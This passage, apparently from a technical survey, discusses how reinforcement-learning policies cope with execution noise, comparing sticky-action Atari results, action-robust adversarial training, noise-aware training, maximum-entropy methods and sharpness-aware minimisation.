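| Game | Brute, exact | Brute, sticky | DQN, exact | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
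| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score. DQN's results ranged from an 11% loss to a 2% gain, and several of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. A third agent, which used SARSA with hand-designed image features, lost between 1% and 19%.

Each agent trained under the same conditions as its test, so these figures include any adjustment the agent made to the noise and don't measure J0(π) − Je(π) for one fixed policy. DQN's small losses show that an agent trained with sticky actions can play these games nearly as well as one trained without them. A DQN agent trained without noise might lose more when the noise first appears.

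Machado and colleagues reproduce a test by Hausknecht and Stone that is closer to a direct comparison. It used HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks, on 61 games. Networks evolved without noise did much worse under several mild kinds of noise. Networks evolved with some noise scored lower in the noise-free games but held up better when the noise increased. We would expect this pattern if nominal value and robustness conflict. However, the noise-free games rewarded memorisation, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

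Noise can also help a trained agent. Machado and colleagues observe that in these games, policies that take some random actions tend to outperform policies that always choose the top-rated action. The average disadvantage in the loss formula is then negative, which is possible because a trained policy is rarely optimal.

The effect of an error also depends on the form of the noise. In the game Q\*bert, one wrong hop can send the character off a pyramid. If a random move replaces the chosen one, the agent may fall without warning. With sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, the agent can release the button just before landing at the edge, and the previous hop is unlikely to repeat long enough to be fatal. A random starting position is a weaker test than either, because the game remains predictable afterwards and methods like the Brute still do well.

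Later benchmarks, such as Robust Gymnasium, test agents under disturbed observations and environments as well as disturbed actions.

### Measuring return at different noise levels

The most direct measurement is a noise sweep, in which an engineer runs a fixed trained policy many times at each of several noise levels and plots its average return. If the noise sometimes replaces the chosen action with another, the return at first falls in a straight line, whose slope is the average disadvantage divided by 1 − γ. If the noise adds small Gaussian errors to the action and Q is smooth, the curve starts flat and bends downward. A curve that stays flat and then drops suddenly suggests a cliff or an instability. If the curves of two policies cross, the more robust policy is the better choice at noise levels above the crossing.

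Rare failures take many test runs to detect. On the short path, a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step means that about 0.5% of trips end in the fee. In a test of 200 trips, there is a 37% chance that none do, which would make the noise look harmless. The engineer can reduce this problem by forcing a slip at a randomly chosen step and multiplying the loss it causes by the known slip rate. This method misses failures that require two slips.

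Each source of noise needs its own sweep, because a policy can tolerate one and fail under another. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully trained simulated robots with different kinds of noise and ran each trained policy 256 times. The table shows results for two training methods on Ant, a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from the rewards of individual steps. Evolution strategies (ES) repeatedly perturb the network's weights and move them towards settings with a higher total reward. The "spread" is the median distance between a run's return and the median return.

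| Noise in training and testing | SAC mean | SAC spread | ES mean | ES spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state only | 7,269 | 1.7 | 5,306 | 0.3 |
| Actions | 6,752 | 119 | 4,349 | 0.9 |
| Observations | −184 | 56 | 4,594 | 0.7 |
| Network weights | −537 | 1.7 | −18 | 0.02 |

SAC performed well with noisy actions but failed with noisy observations, while ES did reasonably well with both. This fits the earlier finding that simulated control agents were more sensitive to disturbed observations than to disturbed actions. But these policies were trained with the noise, so a low score may mean that SAC never learned to walk, rather than that it lost the ability. Noise sizes are also hard to compare across sources, because an error of 0.1 in a joint angle has little in common with an error of 0.1 in a network weight. The range of each sweep should therefore reflect the errors the engineer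 expects in use.

Sweeping each fault separately can miss interactions between faults. Suppose a robot's policy can compensate for either a worn motor or a misaligned camera, but its score drops by 10 points when both faults are present. A sweep of either fault with the other absent would show no loss.

Variance-based sensitivity indices, often called Sobol indices, can reveal such cases. The engineer varies all the noise sources together and divides the variance of the return among them. A source's first-order index is the share of the variance due to that source alone, averaged over the others. Its total index also includes every interaction involving it. In the robot example, each fault has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, so the interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance. These indices measure variation in the return, so the engineer still needs the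 average return to know how much the noise lowers it.

### How much the return varies between runs

Two policies with the same average return can behave very differently. Flageat and colleagues imagine one robot that cooks an excellent breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the rest, and another that cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. They call a policy's ability to perform similarly over many runs "policy reproducibility". Language-model agents can also get different results when they repeat the same task.

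They propose to compare policies by a lower confidence bound,

P − αS,

where P is the average return, S is the spread, and the user chooses α. With α = 0, only the average counts. In the Ant results with noisy actions, SAC has the higher average and ES the smaller spread. ES gets the better score only if α is above about 20, so the user would have to give up 20 points of average return to reduce the spread by one point. Flageat and colleagues report results for α = 2,000, where SAC's score falls to about −232,000. That extreme figure mostly reflects the choice of α, since SAC's spread was less than 2% of its average return.

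The advantage of ES was also less consistent than they suggest. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, TD3, another standard method, had a smaller spread than ES under four of the five kinds of noise. A version of ES that directly rewarded reproducibility reduced the spread on both robots.

Their measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, has a more basic weakness. They chose it because a few unusual runs hardly affect it, but those runs may be the ones the owner cares about. If all of the first robot's good breakfasts are equally good, its spread is zero, because more than half of its results equal the median. The spread is also zero on the short path beside the drop, even though a 5% chance of a slip at each step causes 22.6% of trips to incur the 100-point penalty. The interquartile range, which Flageat and colleagues suggest as an alternative, is zero too, because it excludes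 the worst quarter of the trips. The standard deviation is about 42 points, and the average return over the worst 5% of trips is −105.

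## What does optimising against bad execution achieve?

A designer who knows how often errors occur and what form they take can choose the policy with the highest value under that noise. Often, however, the designer knows only roughly how large the errors can be. In robust optimisation, the designer assumes that errors stay within some limit and do as much harm as that limit allows. A policy chosen on this assumption about the agent's actions is called action-robust.

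### A game against an adversary

The worst-case assumption turns the choice of a policy into a game. The agent picks a policy to make the expected return as high as possible, and an imaginary adversary picks errors to make it as low as possible. Xu and colleagues write the general problem as

max over π of min over U of J(π, U),

where U is whatever is uncertain, such as the observations, the actions or the transition function. Tessler and colleagues study the case where U is a second policy, controlled by the adversary. The two kinds of action error that they distinguish, replacement and blending, give two versions of the game. In the probabilistic version, the adversary chooses the action that replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the noisy version, it chooses the action b in the blend (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action.

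The noisy version makes sense only if actions are numbers, such as forces or angles. With α = 0, both versions reduce to the ordinary problem.

Let W(π) be the expected return of π against the most harmful adversary. In the probabilistic version, the expected return is at least W(π) whenever some other action replaces the agent's with probability at most α at each step, independently of earlier steps, whatever that other action is. This includes exact execution, because an adversary that copied the agent would change nothing, so W(π) never exceeds J0(π).

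The guarantee doesn't cover errors that come in bursts. Suppose an agent walks ten steps one row back from a drop and falls only if it slips twice in a row. With independent slips at a rate of 5%, about 2% of trips end in a fall. If the agent instead slips at every step on the 5% of days when the ground is wet, and never on other days, 5% of trips end in a fall.

When errors are independent, the adversary often does much more harm than random noise of the same frequency. In the cliff-walking exercise, random actions at a rate of 10% give an agent on the edge a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. An adversary with α = 10% would step towards the cliff whenever it acted, so the chance would be 10%. Noise and the adversary are equally harmful in the two-path example, because any slip on the short path counts as a fall.

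### Why one version may require random actions

For the probabilistic version, Liu and colleagues show that the highest value the agent can guarantee from a state s is

V(s) = (1 − α) max Q(s, a) + α min Q(s, b),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the expected V of the next state. The agent's choice and the adversary's appear in separate terms because only one of the two actions reaches the environment. The agent should therefore take the action with the highest Q, whatever the adversary does, and one fixed action per state is enough. This looks as if the agent ignores the adversary, but Q includes the errors that may follow. A step that brings the agent next to a drop has a low Q because the adversary may control the step after it.

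In the noisy version the two actions mix, and a fixed action can be easy to counter. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. Suppose α = 0.2. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, the blend is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the reward is 0.36. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 at random with equal probability, the adversary can't tell which way to push, so its best choice is 0. The blend is then 0.8 or −0.8, and the reward is 0.64. When α is at least 0.5, the adversary can cancel any fixed action.

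The probabilistic version is also a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent plans for the worst transition function and rewards in a given set. Here the set contains every model in which, with probability α, some other policy's action takes effect. Planning for an arbitrary set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Xu and colleagues explain that planning is manageable if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. The set in the probabilistic version is rectangular, so planning for it is manageable.

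In this version, α determines the set, so the designer doesn't have to specify it. But the policy is robust only to changes that a different action could have caused. For example, if a bridge might collapse and no action has the same effect as a collapse, the adversary can't prepare the agent for it.

### How the algorithm finds a robust policy

Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic version by policy iteration, which repeats two steps:

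1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best response. The adversary is now simply part of the environment, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. Hold the resulting values fixed and switch the adversary, in each state, to the action that leads to the lowest value.

The adversary becomes more harmful with each round, so the agent's value falls towards the best guaranteed value. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to remove 99% of the initial error.

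A softer variant moves the adversary only a fraction η of the way towards its new policy, so the error is multiplied by 1 − η + γη each round. With η = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 4,600 rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the soft variant to be less sensitive to errors in the values, and its updates resemble the small steps by which neural networks learn. For the noisy version, the second step is harder because it requires solving a small two-player game in every state.

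To control robots, they adapted the soft variant to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). This method trains one network, the actor, to choose actions, and another, the critic, to estimate Q. They added a second actor for the adversary and changed the critic's target in the probabilistic version to

r + γ[(1 − α)Q(s′, a′) + αQ(s′, b′)],

where a′ and b′ are the two actors' choices in the next state. The convergence proof does not extend to neural networks, so Tessler and colleagues call the method a heuristic. They also trained only actors with fixed actions, although the best policy in the noisy version may be random.

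### Results on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tuned their method on Hopper, a one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three ways of exploring. For each configuration they trained agents from five random seeds and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. The tests had no adversary, but the robot's mass differed from its mass in training.

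In the probabilistic version, α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. The noisy version often did well too, but small changes in its settings could have large effects. For the remaining experiments, Tessler and colleagues used α = 0.1 in both versions and kept the other settings they had chosen on Hopper.

They then tested the agents on other simulated robots, both with random actions sometimes replacing the chosen ones and with altered masses. In most domains, both robust versions outperformed ordinary DDPG, with and without disturbances. The exception they discuss is InvertedPendulum, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than its non-robust counterpart. They suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all.

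The tests used random errors, which resemble motor noise more closely than a deliberate adversary does, so they show that worst-case training can also help with ordinary noise. They are less informative about how much it helps. A full grid of the settings above has 60 combinations for each version, and choosing the best of so many on Hopper makes the robust agents look somewhat better than they are. The results on the other robots are better evidence because Tessler and colleagues did not tune the settings on them.

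Two things could explain why the robust agents did better even without disturbances. The robust objective might lead to better policies, or the adversary's interference might produce more useful training data. To separate these, Tessler and colleagues trained agents with the robust objective on data the agents collected without the adversary. In the noisy version, most of the improvement remained, so the objective was mainly responsible. In the probabilistic version, the improvement required both the objective and the interference. The interference also seems to provide exploration, because these agents beat the baseline even when they explored in no other way.

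Performance fell when Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary several updates for each update of the agent, although in theory the order in which the two players optimise should not matter in the probabilistic version. The agent may have had too few updates, or the stronger adversary may have pushed it towards a poor policy early on. Either way, results from this kind of training depend on the update schedule as well as the objective.

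### How much experience robust learning takes

Planning for an adversary might be expected to require far more experience than ordinary learning. Liu and colleagues show that in the probabilistic version it needn't. Consider a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. To get within d points of the best guaranteed value with high probability, their algorithm requires a number of episodes on the order of

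SAH³/d²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, when d is small. Researchers had already proved that ordinary reinforcement learning requires this many episodes in the worst case. Since α = 0 is the ordinary problem, no algorithm that works for every α can improve on the formula by more than logarithmic factors.

General algorithms for two-player games need more data, by a factor of A or H². Less is needed here because only one action takes effect at a time, so the learner has to find out what each action does in each state, but not what each pair of actions does.

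The algorithm runs in an error-free simulator and adds execution errors itself. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. The agent chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, but with probability α the algorithm replaces it with the action that has the lowest pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the best guaranteed value lies between the two estimates, so the gap between them limits how far the current policy is from the best.

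For 48 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and d = 1, the formula gives 192 million episodes. Liu and colleagues also propose a simpler algorithm that doesn't build a model of the environment, but its bound grows with H⁵ instead of H³, which makes it 10,000 times larger in this example. Both are worst-case bounds, and a particular task may require far fewer episodes.

Liu and colleagues trained agents with α = 0.2 on cliff walking and on the inverted pendulum. At test time, they replaced some actions with random ones or with a fixed harmful one, such as a step towards the cliff or a push to the left. The robust agents generally earned much more reward than agents trained by a comparable non-robust algorithm. So robust training can work for the pendulum, and Tessler and colleagues may have failed there more because of their training method or settings than because of the task.

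### Later tests with other methods

DDPG is a fairly old baseline, and newer methods are less likely to improve by accident. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents robust versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, and of TD3, a refinement of DDPG. The adversary can add any disturbance up to a fixed size to each action. The disturbance that lowers the estimated return most is found by direct search, without training a second actor.

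The TD3 version has two critics, one for exact execution and one for the worst disturbance. The agent maximises

ωQ(s, a) + (1 − ω)Q_adv(s, a + δ),

where δ is the worst disturbance and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on nominal performance. Each term has a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights to increase that term fastest. Nie and colleagues found that the two gradients can conflict, so that a step along one lowers the other term. When this happens, they remove from each gradient the part that points against the other.

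Two goals can favour different updates early in training and still have the same best policy, so conflicting gradients do not by themselves show that optimal performance conflicts with noise tolerance. Nie and colleagues report better robustness against several adversaries with nominal performance maintained, whereas Tessler and colleagues reported improved nominal performance. A weak baseline could account for part of that improvement and so explain the difference, although the adversaries also differ. To find out, researchers would have to tune the robust and ordinary versions of a strong method with equal effort and compare them on the same tasks.

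When the adversary enters training also seems to matter. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) takes policies trained on recorded data and trains them further under harmful disturbances to their actions. The scores below are for the four-legged Ant robot, tested under adversarial disturbances.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Recorded data only | −21.0 |
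| Against the adversary from the start | 24.0 |
| Recorded data, then against the adversary | 91.6 |

The third agent had the advantage of the recorded data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But it fits Tessler and colleagues' suggestion that a strong adversary can prevent an agent from learning the task. On Hopper, an agent trained further without disturbances scored only 16.7 against the adversary. An agent trained further against the adversary scored 89.3 under random disturbances, so worst-case training helped with ordinary noise here too.

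Such tests don't always require a trained adversary. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) describes a search for harmful disturbances using differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidates and evaluates them by their average return over several episodes.

### Can worst-case training be too cautious?

The main objection to this approach is that an agent expecting the worst may give up too much. Suppose the only route to a goal is a five-step bridge. Reaching the goal is worth 1, falling is worth −1, and staying put is worth 0. The agent errs on 20% of steps, and a quarter of those errors push it off the bridge, so it has a 5% chance of falling at each step. Crossing is then worth about 0.55 on average. The action-robust agent, however, plans for an adversary with α = 20% that would push it off whenever it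 could. Against that adversary, crossing is worth −0.34, so the agent stays put. Staying put scores 1 point less than crossing under exact execution and about 0.55 less under the actual noise.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection and also explain it with a narrow bridge. If another route is almost as good, a strong adversary at the bridge usefully teaches the agent to avoid crossing there. If the bridge is the only route, the same adversary makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing. Balancing a pole is like the second case, because there is no other way to do the task.

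They also give an example on a grid with one goal and some cells that end the episode with a penalty. When the adversary could change the agent's movements considerably, the standard robust method avoided the path to the goal altogether. Schott and colleagues blame this kind of result on rectangular sets, which let the adversary choose the worst case in each state independently. This assumption makes robust planning manageable, but it can also make the plan too cautious. Xu and colleagues mention two alternatives, one that links the errors in different states and one that assumes some knowledge of how likely different models are.

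The simplest reply to the objection is to use a smaller α. On the bridge, α should be 5%, the rate of harmful errors, rather than 20%, the rate of all errors. The robust agent then crosses. If the rate of harmful errors varies from state to state, α can vary too, as Tessler and colleagues note. But a designer who can measure that rate in every state may know enough to optimise for the actual noise, without an adversary.

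A small α also limits the possible loss. Shani and colleagues' limit for a known kind of noise has a counterpart here. The policy with the highest guaranteed value in the probabilistic version loses at most αL/(1 − γ) in nominal value, where L is now the largest expected loss from taking the worst action once. The same reasoning applies because the policy's nominal value is at least as high as its guaranteed value. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the nominal loss is at most 0.1L. With the α = 0.1 that Tessler and colleagues used, the limit is 10L, which is too high to be reassuring. Their agents' good nominal scores are an experimental finding that this bound does not explain.

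### Limiting what the agent gives up

A designer can also choose a compromise between nominal and worst-case performance, as on the frontier that Xu and Mannor computed. The weight ω in Nie and colleagues' method is one way to do this. Schott and colleagues restrict the adversary instead. In every state, it must leave the agent able to obtain at least

worst value + β × (nominal value − worst value),

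where β is between 0 and 1 (they write α). If the nominal value is 10, the worst value is 0 and β = 0.3, then a return of at least 3 must remain achievable. On their grid, β = 0.3 was enough for the agent to reach the goal. They also report that intermediate values of β made trained networks robust to disturbances of many sizes while preserving nominal performance.

The agent then behaves roughly as if it were maximising a weighted average, with weight β on the nominal value and 1 − β on the worst value. In the two-path example, an adversary allowed one push per trip reduces the short path from −5 to −105, while the long path stays at −9. The agent takes the short path only if β is above 0.96, so it still avoids the drop at a middling β. If the adversary can destroy all reward everywhere, the method stops encouraging detours, because every action has the same worst value and only the nominal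 values distinguish them.

With a weighted average, the designer doesn't know in advance how much nominal value the agent will give up. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded robustness in reinforcement learning via lexicographic objectives*, set a limit on that loss directly. Their method is lexicographic, meaning that it ranks its objectives: it optimises robustness only among policies whose nominal return is within a chosen tolerance of the best. This is the same idea as light robustness, applied to trained agents.

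Their work concerns observation noise, not execution noise. They measure fragility by the return a policy loses under noise, J0(π) − Je(π). On this measure alone, a policy that takes the same action whatever the observation is perfectly robust, although it may be useless. The limit on nominal loss rules out such policies unless they also perform well. Such a policy is not robust to execution noise, because an agent that always walks straight ahead beside a drop can still slip.

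Jarne Ornia and colleagues train an agent with a penalty for differences between its action probabilities in a state and in a randomly distorted version of that state. During training, a multiplier balances this penalty against the return, giving the return more weight when it falls below the permitted level. That level is set relative to the best return that training finds, which may be lower than the true optimum.

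An earlier version of the work, *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022), reports tests on small grid worlds with lava or moving obstacles. The tolerance was 1% of the best return. Each figure is the median of ten training runs.

| Task | PPO, no noise | PPO, noise | Lexicographic PPO, no noise | Lexicographic PPO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
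| LavaGap | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The robust agents scored at most 0.02 lower than ordinary PPO without noise and 0.15 to 0.54 higher with it. The 0.02 loss on LavaCrossing is about 2%, slightly more than the tolerance but less than the 0.05 uncertainty in that score. The test noise matched the noise assumed in training, which favours the robust agents. When trained with a different kind of noise, they scored 0.93, 0.89 and 0.61 under the same test noise, still well above ordinary PPO.

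A similar limit would suit execution noise, with the value under disturbed actions as the second objective. In the bridge example, a designer who allowed a nominal loss of at most 10% would rule out staying put, because staying put loses the whole reward.

A planner can avoid some excess caution without giving up any protection. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that several policies may have the same worst-case value but perform differently when conditions are better. A standard robust method may return any of them. The paper describes a way to break such ties that requires little more computation than standard robust planning.

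## What does training with noise achieve?

Noise-aware training also prepares an agent for errors, but without an adversary. The designer adds random disturbances like those expected in use, and an ordinary learning algorithm maximises the return averaged over them. If the disturbances in training match those in use, this average is the value under noise, Je, so the best policy in training is πe.

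### Why averaging favours flat peaks

Let x be whatever the noise disturbs, such as an action or a network's weights, and let J(x) be the return. Suppose the noise ξ has mean zero and adds an independent error with variance σ² to each component of x. The expansion that gave the loss from one noisy action then gives

average of J(x + ξ) ≈ J(x) − ½σ²C,

where C is the sum of the curvatures of J at x. Training with noise therefore maximises the return minus a penalty on curvature, even though nobody wrote such a penalty into the objective. The size of the noise sets the weight of the penalty.

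For a fixed policy, the penalty is the return lost to noise. During training, this penalty can change which policy is best. Suppose J has two bell-shaped peaks far apart, one with height 10 and standard deviation 0.1, the other with height 9 and standard deviation 1. At the centre of a peak with height h and standard deviation w, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ reduces the average return to hw/√(w² + σ²).

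| Noise σ | Narrow peak | Wide peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.02 | 9.81 | 9.00 |
| 0.05 | 8.94 | 8.99 |
| 0.10 | 7.07 | 8.96 |
| 0.20 | 4.47 | 8.83 |

The wide peak becomes the better choice when σ exceeds about 0.049. Choosing it lowers noise-free performance by 1, but the gain in performance under noise increases with σ.

A worst-case objective penalises the largest single curvature at a peak rather than the sum of the curvatures, because the most harmful disturbance of size ρ lowers the return by about ½ρ² times the largest curvature. For example, random noise does the same average harm at a peak with a curvature of 0.01 in each of 100 directions as at a peak with a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other 99, because the sums are equal. The worst disturbance does 100 times as much harm at the second peak.

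Unlike the curvature formula, training on sampled noise accounts for sudden drops, but only if the samples reach them often enough for the agent to learn from them.

### Random actuator strength

Doyle's optimal controller became unstable when the actuator was very slightly too strong. To restore some stability margin, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the controller's commands during training by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. They ran their policy search 20 times for each of five values of b, from 0 to 0.4. On average, a larger b gave a wider stability margin but worse performance, so the designer can use b to choose how much performance to give up for a wider margin.

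If δ stays fixed throughout a long run, averaging over δ acts much like taking the worst case. If a controller is unstable for part of the range of δ, its cost there grows without limit and dominates the average, however well the controller does elsewhere.

The effect of training with noise depends heavily on the kind of noise. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that in Doyle's example, stronger random disturbances to the system make the controller's margins even smaller, although a designer might expect them to make it more robust.

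A problem with one variable shows the difference. Let x be a deviation, let the command be −kx, and let the next deviation be the sum of the two. If the actuator adds a random error with variance v to the command, the average square of the next deviation is

(1 − k)²x² + v.

The best choice is k = 1, whatever the value of v. If the actuator instead multiplies the command by 1 + δ, and δ has variance v, the average is

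(1 − k)²x² + vk²x².

Now the penalty grows with the strength of the reaction, and the best choice is k = 1/(1 + v). Errors in the actuator's strength therefore teach the controller to react less strongly, which added noise can't do. In Doyle's problem, stronger disturbances do the opposite. They make the filter correct its estimates more sharply, and a sharper correction leaves less room for error in the actuator. (The fictitious noise that Doyle recommended has a different effect because it enters only through the actuator.)

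Venkataraman and Seiler's second example is a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow overall motion and a fast, lightly damped vibration. The optimal controller has a cost of 0.0072 and tolerates an actuator up to about 0.9% too strong. Twenty-five searches without random actuator strength found policies with costs 4% to 18% higher. Their margins for excess actuator strength ranged from about 1.3% to 31%, so a search that ignores robustness can still find a robust policy by luck. Adding random actuator strength again raised both the typical margin and the typical cost.

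### Noisy demonstrations

Noise has a different purpose in imitation learning. Zhang and colleagues disturb the expert's actions while recording demonstrations, as the older method DART does, so that the recordings include recoveries from mistakes.

Suppose an expert keeps a vehicle in the middle of a lane by steering in proportion to its distance from the middle, with strength k. If the vehicle never leaves the middle, every recorded command is zero, and the learner can't work out k. Noise pushes the vehicle off centre and makes the expert correct it. If the recorded positions have a standard deviation of s, the recorded commands contain random errors with standard deviation τ, and there are n recordings, then the standard error of the learner's estimate of k is

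τ/(s√n).

With τ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.32 if the positions vary by 1 centimetre and 0.03 if they vary by 10 centimetres. But the larger variation makes the average squared deviation during the demonstrations 100 times as large, which could be dangerous on a real road.

The noise improves the data, but the learner should copy the command the expert intended, not the disturbed one. Its target is then still the expert's policy, so this use of noise doesn't in principle require the learner to give up any nominal value.

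### Rewarding randomness

Some learning methods produce noise through the policy itself. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

E[Σ (reward + α × entropy of the policy)],

where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and log n if it chooses evenly among n actions. The weight α sets how much randomness is worth. Soft actor-critic, one of the two methods in Flageat and colleagues' Ant tests, belongs to this family.

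*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach, 2021) proves that this objective also provides robustness. If an adversary can replace the environment's transition function with any other from a certain set, the policy's return is still at least as high as an increasing function of its maximum-entropy score. Raising that score therefore raises the guaranteed minimum return. A larger α enlarges the set. If the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, the set contains every change that moves the expected next state by less than a fixed distance, including the effect of a motor that pushes slightly too hard.

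A guaranteed minimum can be well below the true return, so the policy with the best guarantee isn't necessarily the most robust one. The guarantee holds for the random policy, and it no longer applies directly if the designer switches off the randomness after training.

In one of Eysenbach's experiments, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the experimenters moved the hole to make the robot fail. With shifts of up to 1 centimetre, both an ordinary policy and a maximum-entropy one always succeeded. With shifts of up to 2 centimetres, the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials, while the ordinary policy almost never succeeded. In another task, the robot had to push an object to a target past an obstacle that was absent during training. The ordinary policy always took the shortest route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned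 many routes and often went around it. Eysenbach does not claim that maximum-entropy training outperforms algorithms designed for robustness, and recommends it mainly for its simplicity.

The two-path example shows how this differs from preparing for slips. Suppose two directions are equally good at each of the 9 steps on the long path, while each step on the short path has only one safe direction. The agent can then collect an entropy bonus of 9 × α × log 2, or about 6.2α, on the long path and almost none on the short one. If α is above about 0.64, the bonus outweighs the 4 extra steps, and the agent takes the long path without estimating the slip rate.

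But this threshold would hardly change if the penalty for a fall rose from 100 to 1,000, because the agent controls its own randomness and avoids random steps beside the drop. It can't prevent a worn motor from slipping there, so a heavier penalty makes the detour worthwhile at a much lower slip rate. Adjusting α is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often the hardware fails.

### From flat weights to robust actions

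Training can also add noise to a network's weights. Evolution strategies do this directly, so the curvature argument applies to them. They favour flat maxima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the return.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a more common way to look for flat maxima. At each update, the algorithm:

1. computes the direction in which a change to the weights lowers the return fastest
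2. moves the weights a small distance ρ in that direction
3. computes the best direction for improvement at this worse point
4. goes back to the original weights and changes them in that direction

SAM uses an approximate worst case over nearby weights instead of an average, but it also discourages sharp peaks.

In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) formally connect flatness in the weights to robustness against disturbed actions. They add that this robustness also helps when transitions and rewards change, and they report consistent benefits in a range of simulated environments.

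*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends the argument. If the weights change by a small amount ε, the policy's average action shifts by about Gε, where the matrix G gives the effect of each weight on the action. If the return falls by at most L for any weight change up to size E, it also falls by at most L for any shift in the action that those changes can cause. For example, if changing the weights by one unit can turn the steering by 2 degrees, and the policy tolerates any weight change of up to half a unit, it also tolerates steering errors of about 1 degree.

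Ackermann and colleagues' version assumes that the policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to its actions and that the reward varies smoothly with the action, so it doesn't cover tasks where a small change in action can make the reward drop suddenly. The reverse doesn't hold either, because a policy can tolerate steering errors even when small changes to its weights would greatly affect its performance.

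Rescaling a network's weights can change flatness without changing behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, it computes the same action as with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. But in the second network, the same error in w₂ has ten times the effect on the action, so the curvature in that direction is 100 times as large.

Sharpness measures that allow for scale don't reliably identify the more robust network either. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied such measures to image classifiers. Networks trained with SAM or other common forms of regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting accidents of its training data, often reached sharper minima than networks trained without them, yet were often more accurate and more robust. The study didn't test agents, but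 its results suggest that SAM can help for reasons other than flatness, so a designer who wants tolerance of execution noise should measure that tolerance directly.

### Flatness in simulated robots

Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) made one such measurement in *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They started from SHAC, which learns quickly because its simulator calculates exactly how a small change in an action would affect the outcome. They suspected that these exact gradients lead to sharp maxima, and that the random estimates used by PPO lead to flatter ones. They added an adaptive form of SAM to SHAC, scaling the disturbance to the size of each weight, and compared the result with PPO and the original SHAC.

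The tests replaced the intended action a with (1 − λ)a + λn, where n is uniform random noise. On Ant, the return of ordinary SHAC dropped steeply at λ of about 0.05. The sharpness-aware version had no such drop and had a higher return than PPO up to λ of about 0.15. It also improved robustness on a simulated humanoid, which was more sensitive to noise overall.

The size of the weight disturbance, ρ, seemed to control a tradeoff between peak return and tolerance of action noise. Policies trained with a small ρ did best in conditions close to those in training but lost more as action noise increased. Policies trained with a large ρ had lower peak returns but lost less. Bochem and colleagues found that a larger ρ slowed learning, and that those policies could reach better overall performance with more training. Some of the difference in peak returns may therefore have come from stopping training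 early.

The comparison also gave SAM more computing time. The methods used the same amount of simulated experience, but SAM requires two gradient calculations per update, so training took 71% longer on Ant and 90% longer on the humanoid. Ordinary SHAC might have improved with the same extra time. The results come from only three trained policies per method.

### Safer exploration

Flatness may also reduce harm during training, when an agent still knows little about its surroundings. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) adapts SAM for this purpose. It limits how much the disturbance to the weights can change the policy's action probabilities, which avoids the problem of scale. In the paper's tests, this worked better than the usual limit on how far the weights move.

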